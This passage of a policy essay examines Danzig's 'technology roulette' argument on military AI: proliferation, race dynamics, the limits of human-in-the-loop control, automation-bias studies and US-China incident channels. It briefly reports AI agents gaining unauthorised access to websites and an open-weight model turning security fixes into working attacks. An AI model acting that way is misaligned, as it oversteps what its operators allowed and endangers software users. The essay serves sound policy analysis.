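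Gilli and Gilli (2018) make the best case against this premise in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. They compare two rising powers that tried to copy the leading weapon of their day. Imperial Germany managed to build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought before the First World War. China has had much more trouble matching American stealth fighters, despite foreign investment, huge volumes of trade and extensive espionage. Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become exponentially more complex, and that the added difficulty of imitation cancels out the help imitators get from globalisation and better communications.

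Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, gained through experience and never written down. It is also divided among many people, so stealing the blueprints or kidnapping a key engineer is no longer enough. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, the two brothers said that a modern weapon can be ruined by tiny mistakes, such as impurities in a turbine blade or too much chloroform in the water used to rinse a weld. China had worked on one type of jet engine since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on engines in a decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

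Stealth, one of Danzig's own examples, fits the brothers' account better than his. The first American stealth combat aircraft flew in 1981, and China's J-20 appeared about thirty years later. But the brothers also said in 2019 that the debate about drone warfare had almost completely faded away, and cheap drones have since become central to the war in Ukraine. Their argument seems to work best for the most demanding hardware. *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth*, a 2019 reply in The Diplomat, points out that they say little about the arms trade, which lets a country buy what it cannot build, and that states sign non-proliferation treaties because technical barriers alone are too low.

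Nuclear weapons partly support both sides. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb only four years after the United States. But there are only nine nuclear powers today, though many experts in the 1960s expected dozens, and Danzig himself partly credits arms control. In the worked example, the number of followers matters more than how soon the first one arrives, so the limited spread of nuclear weapons is a real exception to his rule that proliferation "almost invariably closely follows" innovation.

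AI software spreads much faster than jet engines. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had grown slightly since October 2025 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

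Open models are probably further behind than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The newsletter Interconnects objects that such comparisons use simple standard set-ups instead of the coding tools that companies train their models to use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives a longer lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Even these longer estimates are less than a year. The same list reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

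To use a downloaded model as a weapon, however, an armed force still has to connect it to sensors, communications and munitions, the kind of integration that Gilli and Gilli think imitators find hardest. Trager similarly thinks that software for autonomous weapons spreads easily by copying, while building the hardware for large swarms may need the resources of a major state. Danzig's premise is therefore about right for software but too strong for fighter aircraft. A model can also be dangerous without being a weapon. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that when more groups can develop the most advanced AI, it becomes harder for them all to agree to pause.

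### Is the leader really more careful?

Submarine accidents support Danzig's expectation that followers will take less care. The Soviet and Russian fleet has had a much higher accident rate than the American one, which follows unusually strict procedures. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, predicted that Russia and China would probably test their military AI less rigorously than the United States. Gilli and Gilli's findings also suggest that followers may have more accidents, although the two drew a different lesson from them. If tiny mistakes can ruin a complex weapon, a country that copies one imperfectly may end up with a version that fails more often.

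The American record on testing and safety is not especially reassuring. In April 2000 an Osprey aircraft crashed, killing 19 people, because of an aerodynamic effect that the programme had not fully tested. Pressure to keep to the schedule had led it to carry out only 33 of the 103 planned tests. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, a decision that the Pentagon's top acquisition official later called "acquisition malpractice". In 2019 the RAND Corporation found that the Defense Department's testing was nowhere close to ensuring the safety of AI applications. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the United States is lowering its safety thresholds to adopt military AI faster, and that this may put it at a disadvantage against China.

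The leader also encounters each danger first. Followers can learn from its accidents if they hear about them, and they may receive a more mature version of the technology. During the Cold War, for example, the United States developed electronic locks that prevent unauthorised arming of nuclear weapons, and shared the idea with the Soviet Union.

The example depends on which country is more careful. If the leader's yearly risk were 4 percent instead of 0.5, the total would be 11.5 percent, and halving the leader's risk would lower the total to 9.6. Reform at home would then be one of the best things the United States could do. Danzig's conclusion that the total grows as more countries acquire the technology would still hold, since even careful followers add some risk.

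### The case for staying ahead

Falling behind in technology is still dangerous. Scharre cites the experience of countries that industrialised late. China's share of the world's manufacturing output fell from about a third in 1790 to 6 percent in 1900, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. A country that gave up a powerful technology to avoid accidents might lose its independence to one that did not.

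Restraint by the leader might not prevent many accidents either. If the leader in the worked example abandoned the technology and the four followers kept theirs, the total risk would fall only from 8.2 to 7.8 percent. Restraint would prevent more accidents if the followers depended on copying the leader, but von Neumann's argument suggests that they would often develop the technology anyway. This is probably the best reason to accept the pursuit of superiority, as Danzig does.

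A lead may also leave more time for safety, since a country far ahead of its rivals can delay a weapon to test it further. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this idea mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. They think the model could also apply to other technologies where finishing first is a large advantage.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and it chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

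Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds a risk of ε with no benefit. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so every team chooses that level, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when enmity is greater, and more precautions when μ is larger, because skill then matters more than risk-taking.

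If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one always wins. It chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A team barely ahead of a hated rival drops almost all its precautions to stay in front, while a team with a lead of at least e chooses complete safety.

The probabilities of disaster below follow from the paper's formulas when μ is 2.

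| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, a long lead makes the winner safer, as advocates of superiority argue. But the danger rises when the lead shrinks or more competitors join, and proliferation causes both. A four-month lead allows at most four months of extra testing. In these cases, knowing more about rivals' capabilities also increases the danger, and governments spend heavily to get that knowledge.

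The model's race also ends when the first team finishes, so it leaves out most of what worries Danzig, which is that several countries will later own the technology and any of them can have an accident. A lead reduces that risk only if the leader uses it to develop safeguards that the others will adopt. It helps least where a single accident could harm everyone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls developing superintelligence without agreement that people could control it an extreme case of "technology roulette".

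### Cutting corners without an arms race

Scharre argues that military AI competition is not an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two or more rivals to increase their military spending abnormally fast. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent a year. By one estimate, the Department of Defense spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Private companies invested most of the money in AI, and most of their investment did not go into weapons.

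Danzig prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. If one military automates to react faster, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, and all of them could end up with wars that are harder to control and no lasting advantage. Financial markets have had a similar problem with high-speed trading, which has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too quickly. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on such limits themselves.

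The same pressure can shorten testing. Armed forces normally want reliable weapons, but if they believe, even mistakenly, that a rival is about to field an AI system, they may accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Foreign Affairs' *Killer Apps* (2019) goes further, arguing that the real danger for each country is that talk of a race will make everyone rush, not that it will fall behind. That seems too strong given what happened to the countries that industrialised late, but both dangers can exist at once.

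The Pentagon buys things slowly, but Scharre argues that a programme can be slow overall and still rush the steps that matter for safety. The F-35 went into production too early, even though it took 25 years to get from conception to its first operational deployment.

Scharre wants the United States to test its systems properly, avoid talk of an arms race and encourage other states to do the same. He does not want it to stop competing. He also disputes some senior defence leaders' assumption that safety burdens the United States but not its rivals. Thorough testing takes time at first, but an armed force whose systems do what it intends has an advantage over one whose systems do not. If that is right, safety and winning conflict less than the race model implies, at least for armed forces that expect to use their weapons repeatedly.

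## Whether a human in the loop keeps control

Pentagon officials often answer fears about autonomous weapons by promising to keep a human in the loop. Danzig writes in his executive summary that this safeguard appears "on inspection to be of little and declining benefit", but he does not give his reasons there.

He said more to Breaking Defense, telling its reporter that designers should recognise that "we can't rely on the human as much as we'd like to think". The article suggests four reasons. The operator may see only what the machine reports, have too little time to check it, not understand the system, or be bound by a plan too complex to alter. The article attributes one historical example, the outbreak of the First World War, to Danzig by name. It attributes the others, including the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the crash of Air France 447, to "Danzig's work and other sources". Breaking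 Defense may have chosen some of these itself, since it had already discussed such cases in a series called "Artificial Stupidity".

People also use the phrase "in the loop" loosely. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper addressed to Congress, distinguishes three arrangements. A human in the loop must approve the weapon's action. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself unless a supervisor intervenes. With a human out of the loop, nobody can correct the weapon in time.

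### Patriot: one screen and ten seconds

The Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and more crowded skies, where a computer is more likely to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, set out the dangers in a 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

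On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the soldiers thought they were defending themselves and had less than ten seconds to respond. According to The National Interest's *Fact: U.S. Air Force Pilots Hated and Feared Army Patriot Missiles*, the British ultimately blamed the Tornado's identification equipment, while an unofficial account blamed Patriot's computer. In both accounts, the soldiers relied on incorrect information on their screen.

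Accounts of what the soldiers did also differ. In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, they follow the computer's recommendation to fire, which would put them in the loop, whereas in the Breaking Defense article they fail to override the computer in time, which would put them on the loop. It is hard to see what difference the distinction made to soldiers with one screen and ten seconds.

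Commanders then tried to add a human step. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. He either didn't know or didn't remember that a ready launcher would fire at once. The interceptor flew towards the false track until its seeker found a US Navy F-18, which it hit, killing the pilot.

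This second case is stronger evidence than the first against relying on a human in the loop. The weapon could not fire until a person acted, and he acted without realising what his order would do. Hawley reports that two of Patriot's 11 engagements of supposed missiles in the war hit friendly aircraft. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". *Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the software was developed, which a crew also cannot correct in ten seconds.

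### Air France 447: control without understanding

In 2009 a minor sensor fault switched off the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 and returned the airliner to full manual control. The pilots then had all the authority they needed, but the junior pilot at the controls apparently panicked and pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, which the computers would normally have prevented. All 228 people on board died.

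Automation makes this kind of failure more likely because it gives operators less practice. Hawley observes that operators who mostly watch a machine are slower to notice problems and take over, and that they can lose basic skills over the years. They need more training than their predecessors because they must understand both the task and the machine. However, CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a set of case studies from Georgetown University, finds that confusing interfaces contribute to over-reliance on automation even among highly trained users such as pilots.

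Airline pilots routinely take over from the autopilot, almost always safely. But a machine tends to hand over control unexpectedly, in the situations that it cannot manage and that the person has practised least.

Some military systems may be too complex for anyone to understand well enough to control. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes how the computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Parnas argued that the human mind cannot fully comprehend all the conditions that arise when the parts of such software interact. Armed forces normally repair software in the field, and programmers had sometimes flown out to ships by helicopter to do it, but a missile attack would last only 30 to 90 minutes, too short a time for such repairs.

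### Germany in 1914, and nuclear plans today

Danzig's own example involves no automation. In 1914 the German Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without also involving France. His generals told him he could not, because the mobilisation plan was so intricate that changing it would throw the army into chaos and ensure defeat.

The Kaiser had the authority to decide and enough time to ask a sensible question, but he had no alternative plan and no way to check whether his generals were right. The planners had in effect made the decision years earlier. Breaking Defense points out that AI could help by revising a complex plan quickly and giving a leader the options the Kaiser lacked. It could also produce a plan that no general understands, and then nobody could explain to the leader why an option was missing.

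Leaders facing a nuclear attack would be in a similar position, but with much less time. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit. One said that a leader warned of an attack must choose quickly among predetermined options, probably without knowing how to adjust them, and that an adversary might predict the choice. Another worried that briefings written by AI could look so polished that a president would assume experienced people had already weighed the information.

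The study by Shaw and colleagues grew out of a concern that having a human in the loop of nuclear command is "necessary but insufficient", because an enemy can corrupt what the human knows. Faked audio of a trusted adviser, poisoned data or attacks on sensors could lead to "good decisions based on bad information". The 2024 statement by the American and Chinese presidents that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons does not address this problem. Shaw and colleagues report a range of opinions from their interviews, not a consensus, and describe what could happen without estimating how likely it is.

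### Petrov's decision

The most famous example used to argue for keeping a human in the loop is Stanislav Petrov. He was on duty on 26 September 1983 when Soviet satellites reported an American missile attack. Ground-based radars would also have detected real missiles as they came over the horizon, but they showed nothing. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning, and he was right. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the false alarm. Paul Scharre, who tells the story in *Army of None*, argues that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

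Petrov had most of what the Patriot crews lacked. The radars gave him a second source of information, he had some time to think, and he could report a malfunction instead of an attack. His case therefore fits Danzig's reasoning better than it first appears to. But it still refutes any claim that human judgment is useless, and it involved the decision where a mistake would have done the most harm.

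Relying on another Petrov would still be rash. He thought the alarm was as likely to be real as false, so a different officer with the same information might have reported an attack. A designer could also have programmed a machine to wait until the radars confirmed the satellites' report, but a person can doubt a machine for a reason that nobody thought of in advance.

### Responsibility and the American rule

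Some people want a human in the loop whether or not it prevents errors. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he didn't "think it's reasonable to put robots in charge" of whether to take a human life. There is also a legal reason to have one, because courts and commanders need someone to hold responsible. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, expects armed forces to assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems much as they already do when a ship runs aground.

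Danzig's claim is about control, so he could accept all of this. But it can be unfair to hold people responsible for what they don't control. After the F-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and the board was judging with hindsight.

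American policy does not strictly require a human in the loop. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. While Selva was in office, an article published by the Stanley Center noted that the military had no full, formal definition of this requirement. The 2023 version of the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A commander might therefore exercise the judgment earlier, when deciding where and when to activate the weapon. Commentators sometimes describe the rule as stricter. In September 2026, War Room, the Army War College's online journal, described current policy as keeping a human in the loop for lethal decisions.

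Kahn thinks the looser wording is right, because a person's intervention can make things worse. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the plane's computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck. The Navy's flight manual tells pilots to "attempt to remain out of the loop" and watch closely. Manual corrections at that moment make a crash more likely.

Hawley's experience suggests that a flexible rule can end up requiring very little. For about 20 years, systems such as Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined the term. Hawley writes that in practice it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

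### What the experiments found

Researchers can measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia.

The participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the picture obscured. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the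 advice was right. In some rounds, the participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

Participants changed their answers more often when they believed the adviser was well tested. Automation bias was worst among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered the study's quiz questions about AI.

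In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table shows the share of answers each group changed.

| Adviser | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
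| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives higher overall averages, 14 percent for the cadets and 23 percent for the public, but the ratio between the groups is similar.

The cadets changed their answers less often than the public and paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain this, though they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds they were right 77 percent of the time. The public were right only 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Skill at recognising aircraft doesn't so easily explain why the cadets distinguished between tested and untested advisers, so that result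 is more encouraging.

In the easier rounds, participants could check every answer against a guide. Even so, the public followed wrong advice in 9 percent of the trials with an AI adviser. Given the random assignment, about half of the advice should have been wrong, so the public probably followed closer to 18 percent of the wrong advice.

Unlike the Patriot crews, these participants could see the aircraft for themselves. The experiment measures how much people trust a machine when they have other evidence, so it cannot show how they would do without any. Nobody's life depended on their answers, either.

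People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues count the Vincennes shootdown as an example, because the crew rejected correct information from Aegis.

### Why the benefit might decline

Danzig's word "declining" has a simple arithmetical basis, which some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a machine is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and its operator catches half of those errors but also overrides 2 percent of its correct answers. The operator reduces the total error rate from 10 percent to 6.8 percent (5 percent missed and 1.8 percent added). If engineers then reduce the machine's error rate to 1 percent, the same operator raises the total to about 2.5 percent. With these figures, the operator adds more errors than they catch once the machine's error rate falls below about 4 percent.

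In practice, the operator would probably also catch a smaller share of the errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Operators learn to stop checking when the machine goes a long time without a mistake. A general asked Hawley's laboratory how soldiers could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

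The arithmetic, however, doesn't account for some errors being worse than others. Failing to launch a nuclear weapon on a true warning is terrible, but launching one on a false warning could start a war. A person who can only veto a launch may therefore be worth having even if most of the vetoes are mistaken.

Speed and volume also make human checks less effective. The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to find targets, has let an Army unit of 20 people match a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, so each person has far more to check. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the National Defense University, adds that as such systems take over filtering and ranking information, they narrow a person's judgment before the person begins to deliberate.

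### When the safeguard works

A human in the loop keeps control when they have information from outside the machine, time to use it, training in how the machine fails and a real alternative to approving. If one is missing, the control is likely to be nominal. Danzig's judgment is about right for air defence and other fast operations but too sweeping for slower ones, where people do catch errors. For example, Maven's image recognition had been trained mainly on pictures of the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the United States tried to use it to follow refugees in Ukraine in 2022, users noticed that it worked badly, and the programme added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

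Time is the easiest of these conditions to write into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. The group bases the figure partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, and argues that people can form almost no picture of a situation in under three seconds and gain little after seven. But it also argues in the same paper that Patriot operators with ten seconds or less could not meaningfully override the machine. A five-second minimum would rule out the most hopeless cases but would not give anyone much control. The group says its proposal is necessary for meaningful oversight but does not guarantee it.

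Training takes longer to fix. Hawley wants crews to work through hard cases so that they learn when they can trust the system and when they should question it. After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong and taught trainees to question its identifications. But it did not lengthen the training much, and soldiers still changed jobs before they became experts.

Hawley supports automatic operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm human operators. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. That put a human back in control, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. The Patriots did not fire again during the invasion, and luckily Iraq launched no more missiles for them to intercept.

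## The recommendations and what became of them

If human operators offer less protection than officials hope, planners and designers have to provide more. According to CNAS, the report makes five recommendations to help the United States reduce accidents and limit their harm. Danzig's executive summary presents the advice as three tasks: plan for accidents, design systems that fail less badly and recover, and work with opponents. Governments have since acted on parts of all three, but they had many other reasons to do so, and the timing doesn't prove that Danzig influenced them.

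### Planning for accidents

Danzig wants the American military to presume that it will be a victim of accidents, emergent effects and sabotage, and to shift some of its effort from preparing for hostile acts to preparing for inadvertent ones. This would require different plans, because commanders who have been attacked look for the attacker and decide how to respond, while after an accident they need to stop the system, warn everyone it might affect and convince other governments that nobody meant it to happen.

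This advice makes sense even if nobody can estimate the probability of an accident. The expected harm is that probability multiplied by the damage the accident would do, so preparation that halves the damage halves the expected harm, whatever the probability is. Planners who can't tell whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand can therefore still choose between two ways of limiting the damage. But they can't work out how much money to spend, because that depends on the probability.

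American planning for accidents is probably most advanced in biology. Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA when Danzig was writing, told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that the country was about five years behind where it needed to be in biosecurity. He worried about laboratory accidents as well as attacks and natural pandemics. He described experiments on mousepox in which changing one gene unexpectedly made the virus resistant to every existing vaccine and antiviral drug. He concluded that the country needs defences that work against many pathogens, including unforeseen ones.

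In September 2018 the Trump administration published a National Biodefense Strategy that covered accidental releases alongside natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks. But when Covid-19 arrived in early 2020, the United States was short of tests and masks.

There is less to report on military AI. The National Security Commission on AI published its 756-page final report in 2021, and many of its proposals have become law or Pentagon directives. But the report gave only four pages to reducing the risk of unintended escalation. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that promotes limits on weapons, examined the report and complains that those pages were buried in a long list of proposals for "accelerating the weaponization of AI". Page counts are a crude measure, but this one is consistent with Danzig's complaint about where the effort goes.

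### Designing for failure

Military designers normally want a system to do its job efficiently. Danzig asks them to give more weight to what happens when it fails. These aims can conflict. A network in which every computer shares its data is efficient, but a fault in one computer can spread to all of them. Dividing the network into compartments makes it slower and less convenient but limits how far a fault can spread.

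Leaving technology out of a system can be safer than adding a safeguard. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, attributes the past safety of nuclear command systems to conservative engineering, which kept software out of critical functions. She now recommends using less technology in those systems. Her advice is worth weighing against Danzig's because Perrow warned that safety devices can cause accidents.

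### IARPA's six questions

A government has the most freedom to limit a technology before anyone builds it, and the IARPA checklist that Danzig reproduces is meant for that stage. Breaking Defense gives all six questions, paraphrased below. As an example, suppose IARPA is considering an AI system that finds security flaws in widely used software and writes programs to exploit them. The example and the answers are not Danzig's.

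1. How quickly could a major state turn the technology into a weapon once it knew about it, and how quickly could a terrorist group as well funded as al-Qaeda was in the 2000s? A major state would probably need less than a year, judging by how closely open-weight models follow closed ones. A terrorist group could download such a model just as soon, but it would still need people who could choose targets and run an operation.
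2. Would the agency be sorry it had developed the technology if someone leaked, stole or copied it, and would the advantage of being first last? The theft of EternalBlue suggests that the agency might be very sorry. Its advantage would shrink whenever a rival found the same flaw or a manufacturer repaired it.
3. Could foreign intelligence services misread the programme, and how could the agency make that less likely? An analyst in Beijing who learned that American spies were collecting flaws in power-station software would suspect that they were preparing an attack. The agency could report the flaws to the manufacturers. That would be convincing because the agency would lose the chance to use them.
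4. Can the agency develop defences first, or at the same time? This is the most encouraging answer, since the search that finds a flaw also tells the owner what to repair. Owners would need a head start, because repairs take time to reach every machine.
5. Can designers make the technology harder to steal, copy and mass-produce? They can to some extent. The agency could keep the model on a few guarded computers and let analysts send it requests, so that no analyst ever held a copy. If someone did copy the model, nothing in it would prevent further copies.
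6. What could red teams (outsiders who look for weaknesses) do to help answer these questions, and whose opinion would the programme manager respect? One team could try to steal the model and another could argue against building it. The engineers who maintain hospital software would be worth asking, since they would have to deal with a leak.

A sensible manager given these answers would fund the part of the project that finds and repairs flaws, but hesitate over the part that writes attacks. However, the checklist has no pass mark, and managers who want their programmes to go ahead have a reason to answer optimistically. The checklist is useful mainly because it makes managers think about leaks early. Matheny said that agencies should start asking, as part of their research process, "what happens if our security measures fail".

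The checklist also covers only the programmes IARPA pays for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's point that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies are driving AI. A company can train a model capable of finding security flaws without first answering IARPA's questions.

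### Off switches and red teams

Matheny also asked whether a technology had built-in safeguards to stop anyone from turning a leaked copy against the United States. Danzig suggested off switches as one way to stop AI from spreading out of control, and gave Stuxnet as his model. The worm checked the computer's clock and stopped spreading after 24 June 2012, a date written into its code, so its makers did not have to find the copies to stop them.

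Stuxnet had already spread far beyond its target almost two years before its expiry date. An expiry date limits how long a program spreads, but the program can still spread widely before then. It is also little use against theft, because a thief who understands the code can remove the date.

DARPA's Safe Genes programme has tried to design similar switches for altered DNA. One method is to insert genes that, when triggered by a particular enzyme, suppress the other altered genes. Organisms can lose such a switch through mutation, and the ones that lose it survive and multiply.

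Suppose, for illustration, that the switch fails in one organism in a million. Triggering it in a population of a billion would then leave about a thousand survivors. Adding a second switch that fails equally often and independently would reduce the expected number of survivors to 0.001, because both switches would fail in only one organism in a trillion. But if one common mutation could disable both switches, the second would add very little.

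Danzig also urged the military to test its systems harder against error and to use red teams extensively to bring in outside views and avoid groupthink. Red teams usually play the enemy, but to find the failures Danzig worries about, they would also have to play a tired operator, a contractor who skips a check or another country's software. The military would then have to fix the problems they found. In its 2018 review of new weapon systems, the Government Accountability Office mentioned a programme that had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test.

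In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles, which say AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last two are close to Danzig's advice. "Reliable" means the department will define each system's uses and test it for them throughout its life. "Governable" means people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

The principles don't specify how much testing is enough, although RAND had criticised the department's testing the year before. The department has accepted much of Danzig's advice in writing, but in May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, cut about half the staff of the office that oversees operational testing of major weapons.

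### Working with opponents

Danzig calls this the most demanding task. American safety measures cannot prevent other countries' accidents, so he wants the United States to help its opponents control their own technology. He lists five ways to do it:

- Agreed reporting systems let one government tell another quickly that something has gone wrong, so that nobody mistakes an accident for an attack. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.
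- Shared controls spread a safety device from one country to others, as happened with the American electronic locks for nuclear weapons.
- Common contingency plans settle in advance who will do what. Two countries might agree, for example, on which networks each would disconnect if a computer virus were spreading through both.
- Norms are shared expectations about behaviour. They have no legal force, but a government that breaks one may lose the trust of others.
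- Treaties are legally binding and often include ways to check that each side is complying.

Governments have made the most progress on norms. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It calls on states to test military AI throughout its life and to be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but not China or Russia, the two adversaries Breaking Defense names in describing Danzig's proposal. The original text also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that provision in a November 2023 revision.

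Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping addressed that omitted point a year later, when they met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not cover the systems that inform the decision. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American plan to connect nuclear command and control to a military-wide network in which AI organises incoming information.

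### The incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding

The agreement Donald Trump and Xi reached in Washington in September 2026 is closer to Danzig's idea of a reporting system. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes announcements in which both governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called these "SI incidents", after "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council called them "AI incidents".

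At a gala in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange, if it happens, could be a first step towards shared controls.

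In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably appoint technical staff.

Triolo thinks the likely trigger for a warning is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, as OpenAI's agents had recently done. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce more warnings and reveal more about each country's systems, while Chan's might leave the channel unused until people had been hurt.

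Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would have the channel cover deliberate attacks that use AI as well as accidents. That would make it harder to run, since a government that had carried out an attack could use the channel to claim it was an accident. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

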